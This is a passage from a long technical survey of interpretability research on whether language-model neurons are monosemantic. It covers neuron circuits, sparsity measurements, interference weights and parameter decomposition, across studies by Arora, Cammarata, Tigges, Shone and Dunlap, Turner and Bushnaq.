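Each neuron has its own vectors g and u. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the MLP block's output is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons.

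Earlier comparisons used the components of that summed output as their "neurons". But a single active neuron changes nearly every component of the output, so a computation that runs through one neuron appears to involve thousands of units. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the sum and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinearity acting on each activation separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. Nothing comparable encourages features to line up with individual components of the output.

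The other change concerns how to score a neuron's importance. Most earlier work used integrated gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the original prompt and averages the output's sensitivity along the way. This takes many passes through the model, and the estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which takes one pass. Like the builders of attribution graphs, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. They also freeze the nonlinear part of SiLU. Then

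score = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × gradient in the frozen model

When two factors are multiplied inside the neuron, crediting each with its value times its gradient counts their product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but each would get credit for 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits, so each factor gets 3 and the total is 6.

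The test was subject-verb agreement. "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", and the contrasting prompt, "The athlete that the manager", with "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues picked the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 new pairs. They replaced every other neuron's activation with its average and measured how much of the preference for the right verb survived. They also averaged out only the chosen neurons to see whether the preference disappeared. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and averaging them out removed nearly all of it. About 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons at every token position. Circuits built from SAE features for the MLP blocks were about the same size and about as faithful.

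The neuron circuits also have no error nodes, because neurons are part of the model itself and using them involves no reconstruction error. The SAE circuits could include an error node whenever it scored high enough.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama's neurons. They found small sets of neurons that handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those sets changed the answer. Because they studied Llama, their result doesn't check the published graph for Haiku. But they used no dictionary, which makes it much less likely that the Texas step is a product of dictionary training. Although Arora and colleagues think dictionaries are dispensable, their result is one of the better pieces of independent support for the circuit-tracing researchers.

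A small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function. A neuron with five unrelated functions will usually perform only one of them on any given prompt, so a circuit of such neurons could be just as small. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task, and the sentences were built from templates. The finding held when Arora and colleagues scored the neurons without contrasting prompts, which are not available in ordinary text, but they still tested the circuits on the same kinds of sentence.

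### Cars, cats and dogs

The claim about jobs comes from Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its canonical evidence for superposition. The essay, which Cammarata calls informal and a working hypothesis, begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network.

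One famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. On this reading, the neuron detects a single feature, and it seemed to detect two only because people described it in terms of whole objects.

The other famous case was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and says that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the right shape. The first point is serious, because a network gains nothing by storing a concept where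 no later part can use it. The lack of a second example counts for less, since much of the field turned to dictionaries and stopped looking at neurons.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1, with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a new version with the same size and training data. The new networks stayed easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

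This differs from what the toy models of superposition would lead one to expect. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks too little capacity, the networks packed separate features together. But those features were independent of one another, so merging some of them into a coarser concept would have made no sense. Pictures of cars resemble each other, so a network with limited capacity can save some by ignoring the differences. The toy result may not carry over to data with this much structure. Still, this evidence comes from image classifiers, and language models have to track far more varied things.

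### Offshoots and poles

For language models, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The estimate counts poles, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Since u · x can be positive or negative, a gated neuron can add its fixed vector to the stream or subtract it, and Cammarata examines the two cases separately. By this estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the difference between the two figures can't be attributed to any one of them.

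Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic, even though each step in its development followed from the one before. Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated things share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, so the grouping is arbitrary and a researcher can learn almost nothing from it.

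This account risks being too easy to confirm, because a long enough chain of associations will connect almost any two things. Versions of the model saved during training offer a way to check it. If "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", the neuron should respond to "diy" first, and it should never skip from "iy" straight to an unconnected phrase. Even if every neuron passed that check, part of the superposition problem would remain. When the neuron fires, later layers still need other neurons to distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself", regardless of how the two came to share a neuron.

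Counting poles separately can also miss superposition. A neuron that held two unrelated features, one as +1 and the other as −1, would be a clear case of superposition, but it would count as two clean poles. The 90% figure by itself therefore doesn't show how many whole neurons hold only one feature. If 90% of poles held one feature, and a neuron's two poles were independent in this respect, about 81% of neurons would hold a single feature on each side, and some of those would still hold a different feature on each.

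Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Neurons tend to respond to a broader range of things when they activate weakly. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have extra functions. The Titanic neuron sometimes fires because "boat" is about to come next, which can't be detected with a tool that uses only earlier text. Someone also has to decide whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two, though Cammarata doesn't think such decisions matter much. In small samples of strong activations that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the mixtures were not arbitrary.

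Judging neurons by their strong activations proved unreliable in the SoLU work, so it matters whether a model also uses the weak activations.

### What happens without the weak activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

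On Bushnaq's measure, this is a small degradation. If loss again falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training with about 56% of the compute, compared with a tenth for the GPT-4 SAE. The exponent is only illustrative and the models differ, but the gap is wide. However, 320 active units per layer is far more than the average of about five in the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Anthropic's research model. Dictionaries describe each token much more briefly than neurons do, and the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues were short because each covered only one task.

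The ablation fits another of their findings, that neurons affect later layers mostly when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If so, ignoring weak activations does less harm here than it seems to have done in the SoLU models. But the 2.9% is an average over text, so a weak, usually irrelevant activation may still matter in the rare passage where a researcher most wants an explanation.

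Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does in its strong range. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than starting from the texts that activate it, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect was overwhelmingly larger than the others'. The rest had a few modes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

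The analysis includes random-direction baselines. These are essential because a method for finding a few tidy modes might also find them in an arbitrary mixture of neurons. Tidy modes in neurons are therefore evidence about neurons only to the extent that the modes in random directions are less tidy. The same concern applies to sparse dictionaries trained on random networks.

AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

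- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could restore.
- Using the descriptions, a model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

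The 95% accuracy is limited evidence for the descriptions, because passages that activate a neuron are easy to tell apart from random text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In a thousand ordinary passages, the judge would flag about one correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would make the neuron fire strongly. A harder test would use passages that resemble the description but don't make the neuron fire. The repair result is better evidence. It depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token and measures the effect on the model's own predictions, so a vague description shouldn't do well.

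### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 is active when the model is completing a sentence about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

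This was part of a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers. Shone and Dunlap reconsidered three objections to neurons: that they fire on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. For each objection, they looked at the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream.

They turned such a vector into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in 2026. The lens averages the model's derivatives over many token positions to summarise how small changes at an intermediate layer affect what comes later. The result is one linear map per layer, and applying it to a vector gives a list of related tokens.

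With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition more directly than a count of the inputs that activate a neuron, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector. If it were used for two unrelated concepts, and its vector pointed partly towards each, it would add both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. The result suggests that this rarely happens.

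The strength of the 1% as evidence depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average, and their improved version also filters out spurious tokens. This noise could make a vector look more mixed than it is. The lens could also make a neuron with two roles seem to have one, because a concept that no token expresses well might not appear in the list. The "John" neuron is also an easy case because it is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, and neurons near the end would be expected to promote particular words. In early layers, much of what neurons write is input for other neurons.

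On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. On the third, they confirmed that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread across many neurons but still readable. This also somewhat weakens the argument that models must use superposition because they store more facts than they have neurons. A fact doesn't need its own neuron if several neurons with related meanings can produce it together.

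Their other paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on safety tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are encouraging, because a neuron that responds to many unrelated things would make a poor detector. But a Claude agent or a similarity search picked these neurons because they looked suitable, so the results are weak evidence of how clean a typical neuron is.

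### The number of neurons in use

All the sparsity figures in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the same MLP blocks. The study let each model's loss rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

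In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed rose.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
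| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the rise in Gemma comes from extra layers. The smallest model has 18 layers of 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 62 layers of 21,504. The number of neurons kept per layer grows about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

A falling share of active neurons fits the claim that each neuron becomes more specialised as a model grows, and so is active less often. The number of active neurons matters to anyone who wants to read what a model does on one token, and nobody can read 286,000 neurons. Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer, as the circuits of about 200 neurons show, because most of the active neurons are computing something else. But selecting those few hides most of the activity, as pruning does in an attribution graph.

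The study by inneratom-ai also revises the main figure. Tigges and colleagues left untouched Qwen's shared expert, a block that every token passes through. When it is included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%.

Routing may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. Expert neurons appear unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens before measuring the neurons. The same may not be true of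 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has not run the check on that model. This doesn't affect Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.

Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean* measures sparsity, not whether each neuron has one job. A model could use many neurons per token even if each had a single clear job. The same group has announced a labelling study of the 90% estimate. It would be more useful if it set rules in advance for weak activations, opposite poles and what counts as a related job, because the result could depend heavily on any of them.

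### Which texts, and how much understanding

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire papers, argues that results like theirs depend above all on the texts used to get them. People want interpretability largely to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and an explanation that works on familiar text may fail on strange text. The post suggests testing sequences with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, the odd tokens known to make models misbehave, system prompts and other documents given special emphasis in training, and malicious prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

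These suggestions address a weakness in the ablation result. Setting weak activations to zero does little damage on average, but most of the text being averaged is routine. On an unfamiliar prompt, neurons might combine in unusual ways at moderate strength, and the same cut could do much more damage. Dictionaries also do poorly on unfamiliar prompts, as the mostly unexplained graph for the scrambled request about password-stealing software showed. Neurons at least can't be missing from the graph, so a researcher could measure how much the excluded ones matter on each prompt.

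Other researchers have doubted how much the findings change. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary that also draws on MIT Technology Review, gives three reactions. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, thought Cammarata's essay was hardly more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives people unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

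Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when the essay offered a preliminary audit and a set of reinterpreted examples, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap have published measurements. Hilton's figure and the 90% figure could both be roughly right, though they seem irreconcilable, because naming a neuron's main job is a small part of explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons, together with the attention heads, turn a prompt into an answer. Cammarata accepts part of this argument and told MIT Technology Review that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

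### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

The neuron studies concern the MLP blocks, and superposition could be rare there but common elsewhere in the model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is distinct from polysemantic neurons. The parts of a model also differ enormously in size. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 459,000 neurons read from and write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

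In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/64. If 100 unrelated neurons each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction, a later neuron reading along another unit direction picks up noise of about 10/64, or 0.16. With 4,096 such neurons, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal from a neuron it is meant to detect. A model can tolerate moderate noise if its neurons have thresholds that keep it out of their outputs. But if each neuron were itself a mixture of concepts,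 reading one concept would mean combining several neurons and picking up the other concepts in them, and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

A model might correct such errors with extra computation, but Linsefors thinks the added computation would probably outweigh the benefit. The need for compression is also much greater in the stream, which has to carry information between all the layers. Goodfire researchers used parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler parts, and found fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If the neurons held features in superposition, one would expect more parts than neurons.

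Most of this argument concerns what would be efficient, drawing partly on toy models of computation in superposition, and training doesn't always find the efficient solution. But the argument does make sense of findings that otherwise seem to conflict. Neurons can be mostly readable, as the Goodfire and Anthropic studies suggest, while researchers keep finding more features as they enlarge SAEs trained on the residual stream.

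Researchers at Anthropic disagree about neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still call the neuron basis polysemantic, because each neuron contributes to several features of the computation and does so differently in different contexts. This is closer to the view of Tigges and colleagues than the word "polysemantic" suggests, since a neuron with a Colorado mode and a tornado mode, distinguished by the neurons around it, also contributes to two features depending on context. The two groups would still disagree about how common such neurons are and how much the minor modes matter.

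They have less reason to disagree about the residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through a space with far fewer dimensions, and the same is true of a perfect set of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on a single token, but its stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so the neurons' vectors can't all be at right angles. Many of those neurons may write much the same thing, so 286,000 is not a count of concepts. A graph made of neurons would avoid error nodes and absorption, and an arrow between two neurons would describe the model's own weights. But the graph would still show only the neurons that matter on one prompt, not how their directions overlap with those of the neurons left out.

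## The case that the tangle lies in the weights between features

Even if a language model's features were listed perfectly, with none absorbed, hedged or missing, they would still share the residual stream's limited dimensions. The model's weights would therefore connect pairs of unrelated features. Olah and colleagues call this weight superposition. On this view, an attribution graph looks clean largely because it omits most of these connections.

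### How many accidental connections to expect

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016. This is because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each component has a typical size of 1/√d. If we choose the axes so that a second unit vector lies along one of them, the overlap between the two vectors is the first vector's component on that axis. With 100 unrelated features active, the noise on another feature's readout is about 0.16, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude this noise more than 99.9% of the time.

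A model can tolerate the noise because few of its features are active at once, but someone reading the weights without a prompt has to consider every feature. In a dictionary of 10 million features with random directions, one feature's virtual weights to the others would typically be about 0.016 in size, but the largest would be about 0.08 and nearly 7,000 would be above 0.05. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 would therefore not stand out.

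Directions in a trained model aren't random. Training puts more pressure on the model to separate features that often occur together than features that don't. In one toy network, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features and never activated features from both sets at once. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative.

A graph of a single prompt leaves out nearly all of these weights, because an inactive feature contributes nothing, regardless of its virtual weights. In the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 235 or so features active at one token position form about 55,000 of the dictionary's 900 trillion possible pairs. Accidental connections between active features enter the graph, but most are weak enough for pruning to remove.

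A graph can therefore be accurate about its own prompt but reveal very little about others. If it has no arrow between two features, the virtual weight between them may be close to zero, or one of them may have been inactive on that prompt, in which case another prompt could activate both.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues studied these weights in toy networks, in an informal note that asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. Their first network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, expands them again and applies a ReLU:

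x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Each entry of WᵀW is the virtual weight from one feature to another or to itself. The network only has to copy its input, so it needs only the weights from each feature to itself, and the rest are by-products of the compression. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, the weight from each feature to itself is 1 and every other weight is −0.5.

Under one definition, interference is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the network would have without the compression. In the triangle, each −0.5 is interference because the weight would otherwise be zero. Under the other definition, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. When only one of the three features is active, removing a −0.5 changes nothing, because the ReLU already blocks the negative reading. When two are active, the weight between them halves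 each reading, so removing it helps.

The two definitions give the same result here, but they can differ for useful weights. If compression shrinks a weight from 1 to 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition but not under the second, because the network does worse without the weight.

Olah and colleagues also trained the copying network twice with different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to the corresponding weights in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their one-layer language model, which is one reason to suspect interference there.

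Size is a poor way to tell the two kinds of weight apart. For the base64 feature in that language model, the weights that made sense and those that didn't overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a second toy network, which had to compute something more complicated than a copy, using 128 features in 16 dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that no size cutoff can separate the two kinds when they overlap like this.

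Applying either definition to every weight is impractical in a large model. For the 30 million features in Haiku's dictionary, the second definition would require up to 900 trillion ablations. Olah and colleagues therefore tried scores that take less compute, such as a weight's average effect on its target and how often it has any effect. These scores weren't perfect at identifying useful weights, but they looked much more promising for keeping the weights that mattered most to the loss.

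Whether researchers need to understand interference weights depends on their purpose. Olah and colleagues think work on alignment can probably ignore these weights, though they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If that is right, a graph of an ordinary prompt could omit the connections an attacker would use.

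### A weight that only does harm

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues identified specific interference weights in a trained language model by measuring their effect on its loss, apparently for the first time. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They described its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get a virtual weight for every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, including connections through attention. Together with an error term for the transcoder, these roughly 331 million virtual weights reproduce the original model exactly.

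The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token is "IN", and the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" increases the score of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

This is strong evidence that interference weights exist. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the strange connection can't be an artifact of the dictionary, as it could be if it linked two dictionary features.

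The model gets the answer right because its three routes make different errors. The direct route from the input favours "Mrs", the route through attention favours "ely", and the route through the MLP block favours "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w into output token j,

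effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only about 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.1%. The same weight therefore counts about 250 times as much in the first case. A weight can be large and have almost no effectiveness if its target is never plausible when its source is active. The "utions" weight scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN".

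Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is removed. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score, or logit, of a token that ends up with a probability of 10%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.065 when that token is wrong and raises it by about 0.935 when it is right. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is right more than about 6.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The team computed effectiveness for every virtual weight, but estimated helpfulness only for a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens of text.

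About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and most of the remaining 40% or so were harmful. Many of these effects were too small for the team to be sure whether they helped or harmed. The total harm was about a thirteenth of the total help. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of virtual weight sizes. The great majority of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, and in each family of connections the best had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight.

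Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss was 3.38.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most of the connections a global reading would have to explain therefore contribute very little, which supports the per-prompt approach. But the useful connections are also numerous. Removing 85% of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million, while the model itself has only 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only about 1% of the original virtual weights, roughly as many as the model has parameters, badly damaged the model.

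Turner and colleagues estimate that a less strict target, keeping 90% of the total helpfulness, would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million. The true figure may be higher, because removing many weights together could do more damage than expected from the individual measurements.

So interference is only part of the tangle. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of units, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, would need fewer connections. Their transcoder had some polysemantic features, and the transformer's loss was still falling when training stopped, so a better transcoder or longer training might change the counts.

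### Reading the weights of individual features

The largest weights can be unreliable for individual features. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, as expected, and those weights are helpful. But a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights stay near the top.

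A third feature responds to newlines, mostly in blocks of code. Its largest positive inputs on the direct route come from the token's position in the text, but attention supplies an almost equal and opposite input, so position has little net effect. The direct weights alone could suggest that the feature tracks position. It relies on attention to detect the surrounding code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off where there is no newline. A large virtual weight can therefore mislead even when it isn't accidental, because another route may cancel its effect.

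There is much less evidence from large models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each one connects were never active together. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the team classified these weights as interference weights without further evidence.

The suggestion is plausible for positive weights, since a feature that normally activates another should often be active alongside it. It is less convincing for negative weights, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will never be active alongside it, even though the weight between them has a real effect. In the one-layer model, Turner and colleagues handled such cases by calculating what the target feature's activation would have been without the weight.

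### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition tries to find the model's working parts in its weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

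W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so in principle the method can separate mechanisms that share directions.

A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training leaves the necessary ones on and turns the others down by varying amounts and in varying combinations. It penalises any change this makes to the model's output and also penalises marking many subcomponents as necessary.

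Varying the combinations matters because two strong effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged. A method that only removed them together could leave both out of its explanation. VPD also removes each one alone, which shifts the output by 3, so it has to count both as necessary.

The same rule discourages the datapoint features that Olah found in transcoders, because a subcomponent that had memorised one input would disturb the output if it stayed on for others. Random combinations rarely include the worst cases, so training also searches for the combinations that disturb the output most.

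Bushnaq and colleagues made 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, which used 9,972 of them, with an average of 205 necessary at each token position. When they varied the number available from half to four times as many, the number used barely changed. Transcoders on the same model used nearly all of their extra capacity, mostly by splitting features. The VPD count is therefore more likely than the transcoder count to reflect a property of the model, though the evidence comes from only one small model.

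The count of live subcomponents also supports Linsefors's view of superposition in MLP neurons. The model's MLP blocks have 12,288 neurons, more than the total number of live subcomponents, many of which are in attention. In the second layer, 386 of the 848 live subcomponents are in attention, which leaves 462 for an MLP block with 3,072 neurons.

The comparison would be stronger if each subcomponent had only one function, but Bushnaq and colleagues found some that seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input along v was strongly positive or strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network that fits 64 circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. Eight subcomponents could implement all 64 circuits, and the penalty on necessary subcomponents would not favor separating the circuits. They added a penalty on frequently used subcomponents to encourage separation,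 but it doesn't guarantee it.

Olah and colleagues raise a related doubt about writing weights as sums of contributions from separate circuits. Suppose two features share one dimension, with one written as +1 and the other as −1, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature's circuit contributed its own weight of 2, the sum would be 4, twice the correct weight. The shared weight could be treated as a single part of the model, but they think this becomes less natural when circuits share their weights only partly.

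### Where parameter decomposition falls short

With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the VPD model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. That is respectable for a decomposition of all the attention and MLP weights at once, since the GPT-4 dictionary did about as much damage in a single layer, but it is still a large drop in ability.

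The supposedly unnecessary subcomponents can also matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the ways of turning them down that most changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

Interference may account for some of this. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add noise of about 1/64 with a random sign. Together they typically add 0.16, because most of the noise cancels. Removing every circuit with negative noise leaves about 50 circuits and raises the total to about 0.8. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want a decomposition to fail for this reason, so they require the search to make the same choices on every text in a batch, which makes the noise on any one text harder to exploit. They still don't know how much robustness to demand.

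VPD is also less reproducible than transcoders trained in the usual way. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.61 for CLTs and 0.81 for per-layer transcoders. They suspect that a model may have many equally faithful decompositions, which would make the low similarity less of a fault.

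The method has a clear advantage in attention, where a subcomponent can span several heads. One pair of subcomponents accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens across the heads of the second layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, that attention disappeared in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

VPD doesn't remove accidental connections, however. Its subcomponents still communicate through the residual stream, so multiplying their vectors gives virtual weights between them. Turner and colleagues expect these weights to contain interference too. Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs for particular prompts and pruned them. Their graph of how the model closes angle brackets shows 14 subcomponents, but they describe the full computation as far more intricate.

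### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The weights would be even harder to untangle if MLP blocks computed more functions than they have neurons, with each function spread over several neurons. Researchers call this computation in superposition. The claim that MLP blocks do this is stronger than the claim that networks store many features in few dimensions, which toy networks clearly do.

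One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than it could have reached by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to the target outputs, which unintentionally included a mixture of the inputs as well as the 100 functions. The network lowered its loss by fitting the mixture. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

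*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) later got a different result by basing the loss on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. If a network makes an error of 1 on half the functions and none on the others, the average loss is 0.5 with either power. If it makes an error of 0.7 on all of them, the average is 0.49 with the square but only 0.24 with the fourth power. The fourth power therefore rewards the network much more for computing every function roughly.

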